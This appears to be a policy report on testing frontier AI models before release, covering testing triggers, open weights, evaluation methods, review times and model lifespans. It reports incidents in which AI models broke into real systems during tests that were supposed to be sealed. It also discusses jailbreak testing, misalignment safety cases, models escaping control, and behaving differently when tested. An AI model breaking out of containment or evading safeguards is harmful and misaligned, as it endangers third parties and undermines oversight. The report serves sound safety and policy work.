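Regulators deciding whether a new model differs enough from an earlier one to need testing have to compare what the models can do. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported. A regulator looking for a new architecture or a large new training run would have found very little. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen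 its safeguards.

A new model should also be compared with the last model that went through full testing. Otherwise a developer could make a series of improvements, each too small to trigger testing, and end up with a far more capable model that no outsider had examined. A new developer has no earlier model, so this comparison cannot be the only trigger for testing.

The most workable approach is probably a simple trigger followed by a more accurate one. Developers would have to run a short screen if their compute or spending passed a threshold. A full test would follow if the screen result passed a fixed danger level or was well above that of the last tested model. To catch both Chinese models in the table, though, the compute threshold for the screen would have to be about 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the European figure. That would cover many more developers, so the screen would have to be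 quick and nearly free.

### Why open weights call for a stricter test

An open-weight release cannot be undone, which affects what to test as well as when. The AI Security Institute points out that monitoring, misuse filters and bans on abusive users all depend on controlling access to the model. Developers lose that control once people can download the model, so a test that counts these safeguards would overstate how safe the released model is. It is safer to test the model with its safeguards removed, and after some further training of the kind a hostile user might attempt.

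The regulator can't correct a mistake after a model's weights are openly released, so it has reason to demand a wider margin of safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes tiers, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. In future, developers might give some weights only to verified users.

Developers who give their models away may earn little from them but still bear the cost of testing. A university or start-up can't spread that cost over millions of subscribers. Exempting weaker models helps, and so would a public tester that screened models for free. Testers should also consider how much risk a new model adds to that from models already available, because blocking the release of a model's weights achieves little if people can already download something equally dangerous.

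*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release applied only to closed models when officials described it to companies in August 2026, though they said they were considering extending it to open-weight ones. Tech Brew suggested that open models were likely left out because a safety review achieves little if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. That is a fair objection to testing the safeguards, but the regulator would still learn what the model can do, which matters more when nobody can withdraw it. Tech Policy Press also published the reply that further training can strip the safety features from closed models too, and nobody takes this as a reason to exempt them from testing.

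### The July letter and the replies to it

Opponents of restrictions set out their case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

The signatories argue that open weights allow start-ups, universities and public bodies to build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. The signatories concede in the letter that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they reject a ban. They argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength, and that outside researchers can find and repair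 flaws in a model they can inspect. Closed models can be breached too, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The letter takes no explicit position on compulsory testing. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, the second phrase rules out any test meant to find a danger before it has hurt someone, though on a looser reading a test result could count as demonstrating the harm. Google signed within days, although Google DeepMind's Hassabis had just proposed compulsory tests, so the company apparently sees no conflict between the two.

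Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He opposed a ban on open weights and called harmless open models a public good, but wanted mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has an obvious commercial interest here, but so do Google and OpenAI, which signed.

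The main disagreement is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei gives biology as a counterexample, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. The letter has more support in software. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

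Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* stays neutral and recommends patience. It predicts that criminals will use open models for hacking and that governments will step in after the first costly attacks, so campaigners gain little by fighting for restrictions now. It admits that waiting may not work for bioterrorism, because attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a large one. If that is right, biological tests are the ones most worth requiring before weights are published.

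### Testing weights published abroad

The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and no American or British law can make them submit a model before they publish it. A voluntary scheme works on companies that want the US government's goodwill, but "China doesn't care about that," according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Testers can sometimes still examine an open model before its weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model through the service and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models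 did so on 20 tasks on average. In the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the browser tasks or the attack.

Defenders had an early warning, but it was based on limited testing. The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run, and their overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. They published no biological results. They also had no power to delay the weights, and had the eleven days only because of Moonshot's own schedule. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, outsiders can only test the model afterwards.

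A government could go further and forbid businesses in its own market from using or hosting untested weights. Moonshot and Z.ai would then have a commercial reason to cooperate, because American cloud providers could not otherwise offer their models. But Amodei points out that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The Tech Policy Press article quotes the reporter Tony Peng making a similar point, that published weights spread around the world in minutes and bad actors abroad would download them. The rule might therefore protect American companies from a faulty model but not protect anyone from criminals who use it.

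Export controls run into the same problem. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality, so it could obey the June directive restricting foreign users only by switching its models off for everyone. A developer cannot switch off a model whose weights have been published, and Khawam thinks controls can still work only at certain chokepoints. Amodei concludes that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China has reason to fear them too.

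### How long holding back a closed model helps

If a regulator blocks a closed model, the public is protected only until someone publishes an open model with the same capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (16 October 2026) gives the latest measurement of that interval, six to seven months for cyber skills. Epoch AI found the score of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, on an index of cyber capability and looked up when the best closed models had been at the same level.

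Other measurements of the gap vary with the tests and the models. The UK institute's July estimate of four to seven months combined two results for GLM-5.2. The model matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on the long simulated attack. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in May 2026, while CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.

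So even a permanent block on a closed model would probably give defenders about half a year to prepare for cyberattacks. That time still has some value if they use it to repair software. If they are slow, attackers can exploit flaws before users receive the fixes. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turned them into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

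The gap may be different for the next dangerous ability. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack only 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, although less reliably. The UK institute warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the sudden jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. Withholding a model may also slow its imitators. Amodei argues that Chinese developers stay within a few months of the frontier partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can't easily do that with a model they can't access.

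When an open equivalent arrives, it may be much cheaper to use. The UK institute calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attack run cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's two comparable models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. A regulator that blocks a closed model for a dangerous ability therefore needs to apply the same standard to the open models that follow. If the threshold for testing has risen as frontier models improved, the open version will be exempt from testing when it is released to everyone.

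## Running the tests and how long they take

A full test of a frontier model combines several kinds of test that take very different amounts of time. Software can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, while a trial with human volunteers may take months. Before testing starts, the tester has to get secure access to the model and then set it up so that it shows everything it can do. Most of the tests can then run in parallel, and the analysis comes last.

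### Getting secure access

The developer normally keeps the model on its own computers and lets the tester send it requests over a network. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the model, including its internal calculations.

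Deeper access gives more accurate results. A tester who can see a model's output probabilities can estimate how often it would give a rare, dangerous answer without asking the same question thousands of times. But deeper access also gives a careless or dishonest tester more to leak. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access might be enough for a minor update and grey-box access for a significant jump in ability. They suggest white-box access for cases such as deployment decisions that depend on the results. Under release approval, that decision always depends on the results, so a regulator following their scheme would have reason to ask for white-box access, although outside testers today often get only black-box access.

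Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). The developer caps the number of requests, and the testers reach the cap before they can run a large or thorough evaluation.

Part of the set-up time goes on security, because a tester that holds a developer's secrets becomes a target. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

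The tester also has to contain the model, since a cyber test involves telling a model without safeguards to attack something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. An outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and the connection was live. Axios reported that OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. Testers should check that the test environment is sealed, even when they are working to a deadline.

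Much of this work can happen before testers receive the model. Testers can rehearse on an older model, and a regulator can set standard terms for access so that nobody has to negotiate them each time. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that the developer appoint one person to deal with the testers.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor tools, a clumsy prompt or too little time. Testers therefore spend the next stage on elicitation. They obtain a version of the model that does not refuse requests, connect it to suitable tools, try different instructions and raise the limit on how much text it may produce while working on a task. With grey-box access, they can also train it briefly on the kind of task they plan to test.

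Short testing windows harm this step most. Charnock and colleagues report that testers with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build tools for the particular model or repeat tests that went wrong. The developer can help with little effort by sharing what it already knows. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, which gave METR some assurance that it had not missed something the company had seen.

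A long testing window has a drawback too, because the developer may keep changing the model during testing, and the public may then get a materially different version from the one tested. A rule could require the developer to submit a near-final version and declare any later changes, and the tester could repeat a sample of the tests on the final version.

### Automated question sets

The quickest tests are sets of questions or small tasks that software can run and mark. Cybersecurity tests usually use "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute gives recent models about five attempts at each task, and on the harder tasks each attempt can use up to 50 million tokens. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

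Each attempt is independent, so a tester with enough capacity can run hundreds at once, but not over a capped, shared connection.

As models improve, existing tests become too easy and no longer show how much the models differ. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, gives results for two OpenAI models on short cyber challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 94%. On finding and exploiting software flaws they scored 100% and 85%, and on evading detection 52% and 51%. The difference was larger on the much longer test described below, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

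Harder tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a tougher version of a popular benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would stop being useful for testing once it became public.

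How the tester asks also affects the score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open formats. Open questions raised the safety score by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Software picked out the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the open ones, so the gap came from the combination of question format and scoring method rather than from any improvement in the models' safety.

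The main experiment used 60,112 scored answers from six models to test how the software around a model affects its measured safety. One common arrangement splits a task into pieces, gives each to a separate copy of the model and merges the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, but the effect differed in direction between models. Claude Opus 4.6's safety score on sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

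These tests covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, and the size of the effect might differ in tests for weapons or hacking. Still, if a law sets a pass mark of 90% without fixing the test format, whoever chooses the format has considerable influence over the result. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

### Expert probing and trials with people

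Specialists also question the model directly. A virologist might pose as a novice and work through a project with the model over many exchanges, checking whether its advice would succeed in a real laboratory. Automated tests would miss a model that gives one wrong step and then corrects it when the user reports a failure. The main requirement is the experts' time. Several experts can work at once, alongside the automated tests, but few people have both the knowledge and the security clearance that the most sensitive work may require. Charnock and colleagues say that outside testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses.

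Researchers run uplift studies to test whether a model would make a person more dangerous, which neither of the other methods shows. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same harmless task as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Only one group can use the model, while the other can usually use the internet. If the group with the model does clearly better, the model is probably the reason.

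Such a study needs many people unless the effect is large. A standard approximation for the number in each group is:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who succeed without the model and p₂ is the share who succeed with it. The constant 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in success from 10% to 40% takes about 30 people per group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, which would still double the number of people able to cause serious harm, takes about 200 per group.

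Getting ethical approval, recruiting 400 novices and supervising them takes weeks. Laboratory work adds further delay, because cells need time to grow and more money cannot speed up their growth. Researchers can prepare the protocol and recruit the volunteers before the model arrives, and can run the study alongside the other tests. It will still usually be the slowest test, so a regulator with a short deadline may have to rely on a study of an earlier model and ask experts how much the new one adds.

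### Simulated networks

The UK institute's latest cyber test is the best documented example of a demanding test that runs quickly. Its "Zero Energy" range simulates the network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. The builders of earlier ranges left a weak route for the model to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route, so the model has to find a way in that nobody intended.

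Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, from 10 to 13 November 2026. The model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the new model's system card on 17 November, and the institute published its findings on 1 December. Testing took only four of the 21 days between its start and the institute's public report.

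Twelve runs at the median length add up to about 185 hours, and four days contain only 96, so the institute must have run about two at a time on average. All twelve runs cost roughly $2,000 in model use, a trivial sum for a government. The larger expense came earlier, when the institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The institute had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer.

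The low price per run matters most when a model fails. If a model's true chance of success is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A dozen straight failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 22%. To rule out rates above 5%, the tester needs 59 straight failures. At the newer model's median cost and duration, 59 runs would cost about $9,900 and take 909 hours. That is 38 days if they run one after another, but less than four if the developer supplies enough capacity to run ten at a time.

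However, more runs cannot make up for a weak set-up. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The institute also regards the successful models' results as a minimum level of ability.

The test did not show whether the model could avoid detection, because nobody was watching the network and responding. The range also had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Thesis9 reports that the next version will have separate tests for starting outside and inside the network. Each run is cheap, but correcting a flaw like this means rebuilding part of the test and repeating the runs, which is hard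 to do in a few days.

### Safeguard tests

The institute ran Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards off, so testers of a closed model still have to test the refusals, filters and monitoring that the developer plans to use at launch.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try many times, so testers also need to know how long a skilled person takes to find a jailbreak that works reliably. By late 2025 this took the British testers several hours, so finding no jailbreak in two hours is weak evidence that a model is secure.

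Safeguard testing is harder to run in parallel than the other tests because each round must wait for the developer to repair the weaknesses found in the previous one. OpenAI says it also repeats old jailbreaks to check that they still fail. Developers also tend to finish safeguards late. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections than the version the institute tested, so a regulator that wanted assurance about the public product would have needed another test after 13 November.

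### Analysis and report

The tests produce transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did. Someone has to read enough of them to learn whether failures were real, whether successes came from cheating, and whether anything alarming happened during the tests.

The number of records to review can be enormous. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a batch of records that staff found in August while assembling material for METR, and that batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. AI can therefore do most of the reading, but it can only check the records that people include.

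In the Zero Energy case, 18 days passed between the last day of testing and the public report. A regulator could act on a private summary much sooner, as long as it allows a few days for checking. The developer also needs a chance to correct factual errors and ask for trade secrets to be removed.

### Judging a whole safety case

Besides test results, a regulator may want to review a safety case, a long document in which the developer argues that the model's limits and the developer's precautions together keep the risk low. Reviewing one takes much longer than running a cyber test.

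Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. One of its main sections deals with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That section's argument rests on eight main claims, two of which divide into four further claims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm. A reviewer has to examine the evidence for each claim and then judge whether the claims together support the conclusion.

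Anthropic had made the report public by 14 August, when SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) appeared. METR's review of the misalignment section came out on 20 October, 67 days after the news story and 97 days after the date on which the report described the models. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so the review took at most eleven weeks, and they may have spent far fewer days working on it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they call their work "relatively lightweight". They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

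METR published a second review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, this time with extensive access to private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Such a warning is of limited use in deciding whether to release a model if it comes almost four months late.

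More access did not settle every question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

Narrower reviews can be faster than wider ones. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is dated 11 February 2026, and METR (2026) received a revised version on 3 March. METR published reviews of both versions on 12 March, 29 days after the first version's date and nine days after receiving the second. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took longer. Its assessment window ran from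 16 February to 16 March, and it came out on 19 May.

### How much time and capacity testers have

The closest thing to an official standard for testing time is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. It treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, testers have had much less time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they now had days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers get short windows and limited access because they depend on developers' goodwill.

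A law could guarantee time and access for testing, but the testing would also need staff. CAISI, with about 30 staff and $15 million a year, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Sexton's memo and the June draft bill in the House would each give it at least $100 million a year.

On the figures above, a dozen Zero Energy runs would cost about 0.014% of CAISI's current budget, and twenty unpublished software flaws for a new benchmark would cost between 7% and 13% of it. Staffing is a tighter limit than money. If a thorough review occupied ten people for a month, CAISI could conduct three at once only by giving up all its other work, and further models would have to wait.

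Some of the capacity for testing may exist elsewhere in government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. However, involving another organisation would add some time to each review.

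### What 14, 30 and 90 days could show

The sample schedules below assume that the tester has already built its tests, agreed the terms of access and secured enough computing capacity, and that the developer does not substantially change the model partway through. Otherwise preparation could use up most of a short review.

A 14-day testing period has ten working days, half the European standard, but it is still longer than several recent evaluations, including the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which appeared a week after the model did. A 30-day period has about 21 working days. According to the Federation of American Scientists, President Trump's June order asks developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before they go to trusted partners. Ninety days would allow a modest uplift study and a review of the safety case if both start in the first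 week or two and the volunteers are ready.

A short review is much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and one success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. Two weeks of failures prove less, because a better set-up might have succeeded. A regulator could therefore act on an alarming result as soon as the tester has checked it, and use the full review period only for models that appear safe.

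| | 14-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | Days 1–2 | Days 1–5 | Days 1–10 |
| Testing | Days 3–11: existing question sets and cyber ranges, brief expert probing, one round of jailbreaks | Days 6–23: the same with more runs and better elicitation, some adapted tests, a second round of jailbreaks after repairs | Days 11–70: the same with new tests built for the model, an uplift study and a review of the safety case |
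| Analysis and report | Days 12–14 | Days 24–30 | Days 71–90 |
| Could establish | Whether the model passes known danger levels on existing tests; whether its safeguards have obvious holes | A firmer estimate of its cyber skills and of what experts can get from it in biology; whether repairs to safeguards work | Whether it gives novices a large advantage on the task studied; whether the developer's overall argument is sound |
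| Could not establish | That a dangerous ability is absent; how much the model helps real people; whether the safety case holds | The effect on novices, unless a study was already under way; a thorough verdict on loss of control or automated research | A small advantage to novices without hundreds of volunteers; that no hidden misalignment exists; the safety of versions changed after testing |

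## Setting a deadline before the model is out of date

Reviewers can establish more in 90 days than in 30, but models go out of date quickly. To set a sensible deadline, a lawmaker needs to know how long models stay useful and which competing models would also have to wait for approval.

### The argument from obsolescence

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett's comparison of AI models with drugs, makes the critics' most forceful case that approval would come too late. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to FDA registration, while AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". If approving a model took as long as it does for a drug, the decision would come a decade or so after the developer had retired the model.

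Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson probably wrote the essay. Its writers say they wrote a 2023 paper on AI licensing, which AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* attributes to Thierer and Chilson. The newsletter's name, Out of Control, also resembles the title of a book by Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, according to Reason's *Neil Chilson* page.

The essay also argues that a late drug hurts the patients with one disease, while a late general-purpose model delays medical diagnosis, software repair and scientific research all at once. It points out that people blame FDA officials when a drug does harm, but hardly ever when patients die waiting for one. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978.

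An AI regulator would face the same incentive. Congress would summon an official who had cleared a dangerous model, but probably not one who had spent an extra month reviewing a safe one. This is a good reason to write a deadline into the law instead of trusting reviewers to hurry.

Others also worry about delays. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepts that the concerns behind Hassett's proposal are legitimate but calls approval the wrong response. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who fears that innovation will "move at the speed of Washington". Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks".

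The comparison with drugs is unfair in one respect. The 10 to 15 years for a drug include finding the molecule, testing it on animals, running trials on people and the FDA's review. The essay compares this with a period of 10 to 15 months for a model, which begins only at release. The equivalent period for a model would begin long before training.

Still, the regulator is responsible for part of that development time. Carpenter (2024) argues in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the main cost of drug approval is the required experiments, not the agency's decision. If an AI law gave the regulator 30 days to decide but started the clock only after months of compulsory tests, the official deadline would exclude most of the delay. The clock should start when the developer hands over a working model, and the deadline should cover the queue, the tests and the decision.

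### How long models last

A model's useful life can end when its developer releases a better one, when a rival's model overtakes it, or when the developer withdraws it. These events can be more than a year apart.

A developer's own next model is usually the first to make its current one out of date. OpenAI's *Changelog* records seven flagship releases from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, not counting smaller and specialised models. The gaps between them ranged from 28 to 98 days, with a median of 66.

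Anthropic's pace is similar. Its *Model deprecations* page gives each current model an earliest retirement date, which appears to fall exactly one year after release. Counting back a year from those dates puts Opus updates 42 to 70 days apart in 2026. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon 236 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In between, it released four models in its cheaper Flash line and described the first as its most intelligent model for sustained work on coding and agent tasks.

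Rivals overtake one another almost as quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led its capability index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of those leaders were overtaken by a model from the same company. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 is followed by its o3-pro. Companies therefore probably stay ahead of their competitors for longer than seven weeks.

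Companies usually withdraw a model much later, on a date that depends on where customers use it. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT about six months after release, as it had announced (OpenAI, 2026). Other companies can keep using the model until 11 December 2026 through the API, which lets them build it into their own products. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires most models from the API, and Anthropic promises 60 days.

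| What ended the model's life | Model | Released | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's next flagship | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| Developer's next flagship | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Developer's next flagship | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Rival overtook it | OpenAI o1 | 17 December 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 104 |
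| Withdrawal from ChatGPT | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 190 |
| Withdrawal from API | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 |
| Withdrawal from API | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 111 |
| Withdrawal from API | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| Withdrawal from API | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
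| Withdrawal from API | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |

So the essay's 10 to 15 months is a fair estimate of the time until withdrawal, though a little short for OpenAI. One exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google offered it at an introductory price that was meant to last until the end of 2026, but by 8 October Google was already sending customers' requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A model can lose much of its commercial value while it is still on sale. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after its release, so the launch price lasted for less time than a 30-day review would have taken. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day as Luna, and 75 days later it was selling GPT-6 Sol at well under half of GPT-5.6 Sol's original price.

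Some customers, however, keep using a model long after better ones appear. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after releasing GPT-5 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. These subscribers still found the older model useful even though it no longer ranked at the top of a capability index.

### How much of a model's life a review uses up

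If the end of a model's life is fixed, the loss from a late start is simple to calculate:

share of useful life lost = delay ÷ useful life

If a model has a useful life of 12 months, a 30-day review takes up about 8% of it and a 90-day review about 25%. For a developer that cares mainly about staying ahead of free open-weight models, the average lead is only four months, and the same reviews take up about 25% and 75% of it.

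| Useful life | 14-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median stay at the top) | 29% | 61% | All of it |
| 66 days (OpenAI's median gap) | 21% | 45% | All of it |
| Four months (lead over open-weight models) | 12% | 25% | 75% |
| 12 months (Claude Opus 4.1 in the API) | 4% | 8% | 25% |
| 16 months (GPT-5 in the API) | 3% | 6% | 18% |

These are shares of time, and the developer could lose a larger share of its revenue. A delay removes the months just after launch, when the model is furthest ahead of its rivals and the developer can charge the most for it. If a model earns half its revenue evenly over its first four months, losing one of those months costs the developer about 12.5% of the total, not 8%.

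The public usually loses less from a delay than the developer does, because people can keep using the previous model. They miss only the new model's improvements, which are small for many tasks.

### If everyone waits

The formula assumes that the review delays a model's release but not the date it becomes outdated. Under a rule that applies equally to everyone, that date would be delayed too.

If every developer had been required to wait 30 days, OpenAI would have released GPT-5.5 on 24 May 2026 instead of 24 April, and GPT-5.6 on 8 August instead of 9 July. The gap between them would still have been 76 days. Rival models would also have come out a month later, so the order of release would have stayed the same. Developers would probably have withdrawn old models later too, since Anthropic, for example, says it retires them to free capacity for new ones.

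The public would get every model a month late for as long as the rule lasted. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a 30-day wait would leave the public about 1.2 points behind, and a 90-day wait about 3.5. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points.

A fixed wait doesn't have to slow the next model, because engineers can train it while the regulator reviews the current one. But it would lengthen the time that a company's own staff have a much better model than anyone outside the company, unless the law also restricted internal use. A wait can also be too long even if it is the same for every model. If all models waited ten years, they would still be released in order, but the public would be using ten-year-old technology.

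### How a model goes out of date in the queue

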